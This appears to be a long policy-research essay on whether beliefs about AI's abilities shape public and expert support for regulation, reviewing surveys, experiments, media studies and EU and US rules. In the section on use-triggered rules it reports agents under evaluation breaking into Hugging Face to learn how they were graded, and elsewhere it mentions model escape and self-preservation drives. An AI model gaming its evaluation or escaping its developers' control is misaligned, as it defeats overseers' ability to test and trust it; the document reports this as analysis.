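The surveys so far show which opinions occur together. To find out whether one opinion produces another, researchers have to change the first and see whether the second changes too. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried this in March 2024 by using forecasts in an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Each of three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, in one of three years (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no forecast. All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

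According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found that reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

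UC Merced's news release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. This is the opposite of what one would expect if nearer dangers were more frightening. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable.

If that is right, the experiment tells us less than it seems to about the effect of believing in powerful AI, because the forecasts didn't make many people believe in it. A message can change support for a policy only as far as it changes some belief that matters to the policy:

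change in support = change in belief × change in support for each unit of belief

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast raises people's estimate of their chance of losing their jobs by 2 percentage points, and that each 10-point rise in that estimate increases support for retraining by 3 points. The forecast would then raise support by 0.6 points. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more between two groups of that size about three times in ten. The experiment could not have detected the 0.6-point effect, even though the belief has a considerable influence on support in this example.

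Menon and Zhang found that participants hardly changed their expectations about when job losses would come, and they describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". So the result is only weak evidence that beliefs about AI's abilities make no difference to policy, but it is fairly good evidence that telling people about experts' timelines is a poor way to create demand for policy. This counts against Newton and Mounk's hope that people will prepare for powerful AI once they are told it is coming.

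### Demonstrations and speeches

Watching AI do your job may be more persuasive than reading that it will. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupations. According to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to changing only beliefs about capability, but seeing a machine do your work also suggests that you may lose your job.

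People can also change their views on policy without becoming frightened. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of their 1,041 working-age British participants direct experience of generative AI. Those participants came to think better of the technology and felt no more at risk from it, yet they were more supportive of progressive social policy. Political scientists have usually assumed that automation makes workers want more protection by making them feel insecure, which would not explain this result. However, social policy is different from AI regulation, so the study doesn't show that users want stricter rules for AI.

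In a survey experiment in October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and had some of them read a speech by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted that they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. A third speech mixed the two and described the future as uncertain.

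In one experiment, people read a politician's optimistic speech about AI, another politician's pessimistic speech, or no speech. Both politicians expected AI to transform the economy, but they disagreed about who would benefit. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Demand for intervention therefore differed by more than nine points between the two groups of readers, although neither speech cast doubt on what AI can do.

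This favours the view that people can separate their beliefs about what AI can do from their worries about how it is used. But the pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, and the optimistic one promised to promote the technology, so some readers may simply have agreed with the politician's proposal. When participants chose among particular policies, each of the three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education.

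Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI on Change.org, but only around 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effect of the speeches on policy preferences had disappeared. An American election and the collapse of the German government had come in between, which may have helped people forget the fictional politician's speeches. But researchers should expect a few paragraphs read once in an online survey to have brief effects, since they are a weak substitute for years of news and conversation.

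One question in the same survey bears on Kagan-Kans's complaint about the "autocomplete" view of AI. Participants could earn money by correctly saying whether chatbots work by prediction, by fixed rules or by an intelligence that copies the human brain. In the control group, 24% chose prediction. The autocomplete view may have influenced left-wing magazines, but by late 2024 most of the public had not picked up even its accurate part, that chatbots work by prediction. It therefore can't explain much about what the public wants from governments.

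In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either a favourable or an unfavourable account of AI's effects on the environment. The favourable account reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. That account presumably included some claim about what AI can do. If so, a higher opinion of AI's abilities went with weaker support for regulation here because the abilities described were beneficial.

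### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Hanna and Bender argued in 2023 that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

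The participants then rated several possible outcomes. In the third and largest experiment, they rated separately whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. They thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than immediate harms, and that a catastrophe was less likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same.

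Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms too. The main sign that it distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment, which had more people.

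That is fairly strong evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about legislators, because a participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a committee has to divide limited hearing time between them.

The experiments also give some support to another of the critics' claims, that warnings of danger make AI look more powerful. None of the critics had measured this, and Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings raised ratings of AI's capability by about a quarter of a point. But the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so it combined what AI could do with what it would do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment, so they added the separate questions about likelihood and impact. People who believe that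 AI might end civilisation also may not conclude that it can handle their email, and the argument that warnings help a company's sales depends on their drawing that conclusion.

Warnings about extinction may not be an effective way to rally the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers had little reason to want this result, since they regard extinction as a real danger and work for campaigning and policy organisations that want the public to demand action on AI. They note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in their own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States,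 Britain, France, Germany and Poland), AI ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

### Who wants more regulation

Polls in 2026 show that most Americans want more regulation of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose "too little". 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, and 42% expected a negative one.

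Pessimists were more likely to want regulation, but many other people wanted it too. Among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and bad and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The last figure is rough, because only about 7% of the sample, or some 90 people, were that optimistic. Still, a sizeable minority of these optimists apparently think AI needs more rules even though they expect it to do good.

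These answers are about AI's effects, not its abilities. Someone may expect a very negative effect because they think AI will be powerful enough to take most jobs, or because they think employers will replace competent people with software that doesn't work. Hinton and Salvaggio could therefore give the same answer. This means we can't use the poll to test whether doubters want less regulation than believers, as Newton and Kagan-Kans suppose they do.

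Separate percentages for what people think AI can do and what rules they want don't show how the two views are related. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an American survey, the median participant expected artificial general intelligence within two years, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. These figures don't show whether people want the ban because they expect the technology so soon. If half the sample expected it within two years, the 63% who wanted a ban could include all of that half or as little as 26% of it.

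No study published in 2026 appears to have compared how capable each person thinks AI is with how strictly that person wants it regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) came closest in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for which they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it needs regulation, and so were people who knew more about it. Political ideology made no clear difference.

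Lundgren and Tallberg also showed participants pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and had them choose one from each pair. The proposals differed at random in their aim, in who would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international, so the researchers could measure how much each feature mattered. People chose proposals meant to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals meant to promote innovation, and this preference was stronger among those who thought AI risky or unpredictable.

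The two measures that predicted support for regulation, knowledge of AI and perceived risk, don't show what people believe AI can do. Participants counted as knowledgeable if they correctly answered three factual questions, to which the answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Marcus and Amodei disagree about what AI can do, but both would count as knowledgeable. For perceived risk, participants placed AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Someone who expects AI to bring enormous benefits and enormous dangers might choose the middle, and so might someone who expects it to do very little.

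An older survey comes closer in one respect, because it measured trust in the technology itself. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed Americans' answers from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems, and people who trusted AI technologies more were less likely to. If doubting AI made people want fewer rules, one might have expected those with less trust to support these measures less. But people can distrust AI without doubting its abilities. Hinton, for example, thinks AI is extremely capable and doesn't trust it at all. The result therefore counts only a little against the claim that doubt leads to neglect.

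A study that measured beliefs about AI's capability directly would have to avoid two mistakes. The first is comparing only people who see equal risk in AI. Believing that AI is powerful could lead someone to want rules by making it seem riskier, and this comparison would hide that effect, which is one of the main ones. The second is relying on a simple correlation. Suppose that strict rules are favored by 70% of people who think AI is very weak, because they fear it will fail, by 50% of those who think it is moderately powerful, and by 70% of those who think it is very powerful. The correlation could be zero even though beliefs about capability made a large difference.

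*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper on the programme of an April 2026 conference, describes a promising design in which researchers correct people's beliefs about how likely their own jobs are to be automated, then measure their economic anxiety and support for public policies. An estimate for someone's own job may shift beliefs more than a general forecast did in Menon and Zhang's experiment, but it would still concern jobs rather than AI's abilities as a whole.

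New experiments are also needed because the public now has more experience with AI. Menon and Zhang, Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston and colleagues all did their main fieldwork in 2024, when most participants had to rely on experts to judge whether AI could replace software engineers within two years. By early 2026, 67% of the people in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey said they had used AI at least a few times in the past month. They can compare a forecast with their own experience, so a paragraph of text may be less likely to sway them, or more likely if it matches that experience.

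## How experts and the press combine the two

Surveys of AI researchers come closer than surveys of the public to showing whether people who expect more from AI also worry more about it. Researchers also shape the debate because journalists quote them and legislators ask for their advice.

### Researchers' expectations and worries

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed nearly 100,000 people who had recently published AI research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the replies. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by topic. The same people answered both questions, so each person's view on AGI can be matched with their main worry.

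Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the problem of aligning AI with human values, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The first group was also more likely to name privacy (5% vs. 2%) and less likely to name hype (2% vs. 10%).

Part of this pattern may arise because researchers could name only one greatest worry, so those who chose hype couldn't also choose extinction. Doubters named hype 8 percentage points more often than believers did, and named existential risk and privacy a combined 7 points less often. Asking researchers to rate every worry would show whether doubters fear extinction less or only fear hype more. Hype is also an awkward category, because worrying that people exaggerate AI's abilities already includes doubting those abilities.

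The believers were not gloomier overall. They were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that they more often thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Some researchers with a low opinion of AI were also worried. One wrote that they did not fear a rogue superintelligence but worried about how people use "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit.

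A smaller survey also links high expectations with hope. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate the same statements about AI's next ten years as 1,100 members of the German public. Experts who thought the developments more likely also saw more benefit in them (a correlation of 0.40) and felt more positive about them (0.39). Among the public, the correlation with benefit was only 0.14, and the correlation with positive feeling was close to zero.

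The experts' expectations did not correlate significantly with the risk they saw. The correlation was 0.14, but with so few experts the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.32. That range includes the public's 0.21, so we can't say that the correlation differs between the two groups.

Among both the experts and the public, people who expected more of AI saw slightly more risk, if anything. The group averages alone would misleadingly suggest that believing in AI makes people less worried, because the experts on average expected more than the public and saw less risk. The experts' higher average expectations also don't show that they rated AI's abilities more highly, since the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would learn faster than humans, become more intelligent than humans and write scientific articles independently.

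### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about catastrophe. Field invited 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 took part, rating nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

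Field compared each person's answers and found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw it as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

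| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
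| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These clusters have more to do with control than with ability. Someone can expect AI to outperform every scientist and still regard it as a tool. People in the tool cluster sound more like Marc Andreessen than Emily Bender. They tended to want AGI built sooner, which suggests they thought it was possible.

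The statement that existing methods can produce AGI, the clearest one about capability, was not among the five with the strongest correlations. This suggests that worry is more closely tied to beliefs about control than to belief in current methods. Among the professional groups, however, safety researchers had the most faith in current methods and were also the most worried. But they made up only about 9% of the sample, roughly ten people, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

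The statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years but wants to prepare now would have to disagree, and so would someone who expects harmless AGI next year. Anyone who used this statement to measure doubt about AI's abilities would find a link between doubt and worry partly because the statement covers both.

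Experts can also think the risks are overstated without dismissing them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of the experts thought both that catastrophic risks were overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, because the two shares, 43% and 77%, add up to 120%.

Field suggests that some people doubt the danger because they don't know the research. Only 15% of experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people) thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about supervising it. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random, and none clearly changed participants' views. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, though a few minutes of reading is a weak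 test of it.

The experts answered before a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the share who believe in current methods may well be higher today. How that belief relates to worry may have changed too.

### Two majorities in one survey

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers about both AI's prospects and its governance. Its report, AAAI (2025), includes a survey of 475 people, about a fifth of them students. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the same survey, 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI.

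The published report gives the two figures side by side but doesn't compare the doubters' priorities with everyone else's. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% held both views. But the figures would fit if every doubter had put safety first, or if only 70% of the doubters and all of the other respondents had. They therefore don't show whether doubters were more or less likely than the others to put safety first.

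Even the 53% is uncertain, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the first figure as 76% of all 475 respondents, but only 31% of them answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, for example. The report also found that 61% favoured regulation as a way to make AI safe, but this comes from the questions on ethics and safety, which a different set of people may have answered. Despite their caution, most respondents either opposed a halt to AGI research or thought nobody could enforce one, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025).

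In the survey, 79% said that public perceptions of AI's abilities don't match reality, which could mean that the public overestimates AI or underestimates it. Rodney Brooks, who chaired that part of the report, told Gizmodo that much public discussion is too accepting of hype. Henry Kautz, who chaired another part, told the same reporter that most of the public, and even most AI researchers, underestimate the best systems. Both could have given the same answer as the 79%, so we can't count that group as doubters.

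### Why tone is not enough

Studies of AI news coverage often measure how positive or frightening the coverage is, and Brauner and colleagues summarise several of them. Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism in thirty years of *New York Times* articles. Sanguinetti and Palomo scored newspaper headlines with an "AI anxiety index" and found that they became more negative after ChatGPT appeared. A study of *Wired* found that both positive and negative sentiment grew stronger.

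A negative tone doesn't show whether a writer doubts what AI can do. Suppose two newspapers each publish 100 articles about AI, 60 of them negative. In one paper, the negative articles all complain that medical software invents symptoms, while in the other they all warn that AI can break into banks. A study of tone would give both papers the same score, even though only the first doubts AI's abilities.

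Recording the type of risk helps only a little, since workers can lose their jobs to good software or to bad software that costs less.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) studied leading figures more directly, using interviews with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. Three of the researchers marked passages about AI's uses and effects, sorted them into hopes and fears, and judged the overall sentiment of each interview. They compared the results with the views of 330 Americans. The public feared losing control of AI, while the people on the list emphasised regulation. But a fear doesn't always show how capable someone thinks AI is. Someone who fears that AI will spread false information could think it is very good at writing propaganda or that it can't get its facts right.

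To answer the question, researchers would have to record whether a speaker accepts, doubts or ignores a particular capability claim, and separately whether the speaker warns of harm. Morris's framework similarly separates effectiveness from valence, but she uses it to describe narratives and doesn't count how often each combination appears.

Researchers would also have to code each speaker's views, not just each article. Each of 100 articles might quote one person who doubts AI's abilities but isn't worried, such as Yann LeCun, and one who is worried but has no such doubts, such as Geoffrey Hinton. Every article would then contain both doubt and worry, although no speaker expressed both. Readers could easily conclude that doubt and worry go together.

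### Riley's nine kinds of skeptic

Benjamin Riley, who calls himself an AI skeptic, describes eight groups of AI critics in Cognitive Resonance and gives Gary Marcus a category of his own. His classification shows how much Casey Newton left out when he divided the critics into two camps.

| Group | People Riley names | What they mainly think |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | Language models are weak at reasoning and abstraction, and enlarging them won't be enough to produce AGI |
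| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy | Language models copy the surface of language, which doesn't show that they understand it |
| Skeptics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang, Eryk Salvaggio | Art and writing express something essential about being human |
| Skeptics of AI in education | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | AI is oversold to schools and does students' thinking for them |
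| Social critics around the research institute DAIR | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | AI continues a long history of technology used for oppression |
| Neo-Luddites | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | AI's business model and its effects on workers are bad |
| The "Princeton school" | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | AI can be useful or harmful, but it won't kill everyone |
| Technical skeptics | Simon Willison, Sean Trott | People should understand how the models work and where they fail |
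| Gary Marcus | – | He fits several of the other groups |

Riley asks whether each of the eight groups thinks AI is "fake" or that it "sucks", in Newton's words. He answers no for all of them except the neo-Luddites, for whom he answers "kind of". The cognitive scientists doubt that larger language models will be enough, but many of them expect progress by other routes. Teachers worry partly because AI can do homework, and Riley points out that a fake technology wouldn't tempt students to let it think for them.

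One weakness of the classification is that it defines some groups by what people believe and others by where they work, so one person can belong to several. Salvaggio appears among the critics of AI art, but his essay on AI safety could equally place him among the social critics. Riley and Morris also seem to disagree about Bender. Morris puts her in a narrative that treats AI as ineffective, while Riley says her group sees the power of AI, and of the people building it, as significant and dangerous. They may both be right, since a company can have great power over workers even if its software is poor.

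Riley's list shows that many combinations of doubt and worry exist, but not which are common. He gives no numbers and says he left out critics concerned with the military, medicine and the environment, among other subjects. Seven of his eight groups reject the "fake" label, but most skeptics might still accept it, because the eighth group, the neo-Luddites, could outnumber all the others combined.

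According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI, and labelled 9.5% of them "sceptical". The largest group, 41%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw high risks and high benefits. But risk and benefit are both effects, so these labels don't show what the scientists thought AI could do.

### Headlines, camps and the word "skeptic"

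A headline has room for either a concern about AI or a claim about what it can do, and readers often infer the other. Morris writes that some people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction may only have meant that the risk was not zero, perhaps over a very long period, but headlines suggested that experts thought extinction might be near. The headlines thus turned a statement of concern into a forecast of what AI would soon be able to do.

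It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and understate how much researchers worry about existential risk. The UCL team described its survey in a Responsible AI UK article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. About 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but a researcher who put misinformation first and extinction a close second would count among the other 97%.

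An earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts gives a very different impression. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about something happening now. But the AI Impacts figure could also be too high if many researchers who find the idea of an existential threat far-fetched declined to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused because he thought the questions promoted that idea.

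Group loyalty may also link the two questions. Field describes the online debate as increasingly "tribal", with people calling one another "doomer" or "accelerationist". AAAI traces an older division to several periods in which AI failed to live up to its promises. Academic researchers learned from these failures to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over that role. People worried about present harms such as discrimination found more support in universities. Some also avoided discussing the far future because they suspected companies of using such talk to make their products seem important.

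Newcomers worried about biased hiring software would therefore have joined colleagues who distrusted forecasts of very powerful AI, while those worried about extinction would have joined colleagues who took such forecasts seriously. Newcomers might adopt their group's view of AI's abilities without examining it. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured how often it happens. AAAI considers the division artificial and notes that both communities have campaigned against autonomous weapons. Of the respondents who answered its questions on ethics and safety, 56% wanted the two communities to coordinate better.

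The word "skeptic" adds to the confusion because writers apply it to different views. The Decoder ran a headline calling most AI researchers "skeptical" about language models achieving AGI, which is a doubt about capability. Field uses "AI risk skepticism" to mean doubt that AGI is dangerous. Riley counts as skeptics some people who think AI is dangerous because of what it can already do. He also includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the label.

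Moving between these meanings can produce a bad argument from true statements:

1. Most AI researchers are skeptics (they doubt that scaling will produce AGI).
2. Skeptics think the dangers of AI are unfounded (this is what Field means by the word).
3. So most AI researchers think the dangers of AI are unfounded.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because "skeptic" changes meaning between the first line and the second. It is also hard to reconcile with Field's survey, in which 77% of experts said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. LeCun is a skeptic in both senses, and Hinton is in neither. A legislator who hears that "AI skeptics" oppose a safety bill can't tell whether the skeptics think the systems it covers will never work or will work without doing harm.

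## Whether rules for AI can avoid the dispute over capability

A legislator who can't tell what the skeptics doubt could look for a rule that makes sense whoever turns out to be right. Much depends on the rule's trigger, the fact that brings a company or a system under it. A *capability-triggered rule* applies once a model reaches a stated level of ability, or of a proxy for ability such as the amount of computing used to train it. A *use-triggered rule* applies because of the task someone gives a system, such as sorting job applications, however well the system does it. A *claim-triggered rule* applies because of what a seller says about a system.

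### Rules triggered by capability

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. The Act classes it as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The company must then notify the European Commission, test the model (partly by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

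These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, says they did not roll back anything already in force.

A capability skeptic can accept much of this. The definition is relative, so some model would count as the most advanced even if the best models were poor. Emily Bender and Dario Amodei could agree on a count of arithmetic steps. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes effects that come from a model's reach, and a mediocre model can have wide reach if many people use it.

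California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing *catastrophic risk*, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Such incidents include help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they can't punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but generally gives developers only 72 hours to report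 an incident.

Someone who thinks that no current model could do such damage can still support these laws, because they mostly require companies to publish and report things. If the skeptic is right, the companies will have little to report. By contrast, SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so someone would have had to decide what each model could do before its release. Whether a rule avoids the dispute over capability therefore depends as much on what it requires as on what triggers it.

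Computing power is also a proxy that goes out of date. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to get the same ability, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train now would take 10²⁶ next year. It would be just as dangerous but no longer above California's threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year. But to choose a new number, the reviewers need some view of what models trained with that much computing can do, which skeptics and believers dispute.

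Congress may replace the state laws altogether. By October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with Congress had leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill would override so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Replying to another critic, Amodei defended Anthropic's record, saying it had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

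### Rules triggered by use

The AI Act also has a list of high-risk uses. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples. A bank's credit-scoring software is on the list whether it predicts defaults well or badly. People who fear it will wrongly reject good borrowers and people who fear it will expose too much about them can therefore support the same rule.

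The dispute over capability returns once the rule applies. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, so somebody has to decide how accurate software that ranks job applicants must be. This is one reason the duties are late. Those for the listed uses should have started in August 2026, but the amendments moved them to 2 December 2027. Similar duties for AI built into products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write the standards that companies will use to show they comply.

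In December 2026 the EU's duties for the most powerful models were in force, but its duties for hiring software, which people can support without believing that AI is powerful, were still a year away. Bender and Hanna could cite this as an example of legislators putting the wrong worry first. The official reason, though, is that a duty to test a model and report on it can start right away, while a duty to be accurate enough has to wait until people agree what a good result would be.

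A ban on a particular use needs no accuracy standard. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. These systems cause harm when they work, whereas campaigners won the earlier ban on emotion recognition in the workplace by arguing that the technology doesn't work. A list of banned uses can include both kinds of system, and a voter can support both bans without having a general opinion of AI.

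A rule triggered by listed uses can miss harm that occurs before anyone has put a system to one of those uses. In 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was still evaluating got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that their earlier work paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing. They had written in 2025 that policy should focus on deployment because that is when benefits and risks are realised. A regulator who followed that advice literally would have had nothing to inspect before the break-in.

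### Rules triggered by claims

The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices and has no special provision for AI. The FTC expects a seller to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A doubter therefore doesn't have to show that a product fails, only that the seller had no good evidence that it works. In 2024 the agency acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's.

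Investors have similar protection against *AI washing*, which means exaggerating a company's use of AI to attract their money. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about how they used AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by saying AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers did most of the work by hand.

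Action against plain falsehoods thus continued under the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025. But in December 2025, after the administration told the FTC to reconsider orders that burden AI innovation, the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC's original complaint concerned the harm the tool could do, not whether it worked as advertised.

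Claim-triggered rules, which penalize companies for false claims about their products, best suit people who doubt what AI can do, and they are among the existing tools that Raji and colleagues wanted regulators to use. People who believe in AI's abilities have no reason to object, since a company with a good product gains when its rivals can't lie about theirs. But these rules do little to address Nabil Hassein's objection to facial recognition that works, because a seller who truthfully advertises an accurate system hasn't deceived anyone.

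Forecasts are harder to police than claims about existing products. American securities law protects many of a listed company's forward-looking statements if suitable warnings accompany them. This protection doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering, such as the one Anthropic has filed for.

| Trigger | Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a skeptic can believe and still accept it |
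|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, by way of computing | EU duties for models with systemic risk | In force | The most advanced models are poor |
| Capability, by way of computing | California's SB 53 | In force | No current model could cause a catastrophe |
| Capability, by way of computing | New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No current model could cause a catastrophe |
| Use | EU duties for high-risk uses | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Hiring software doesn't work |
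| Use | EU ban on generating intimate images without consent | In force | Image generators understand nothing |
| Claim | US law on deceptive advertising and AI washing | In force, applied case by case | Sellers exaggerate most of what they say |

### What opposed forecasters agreed on

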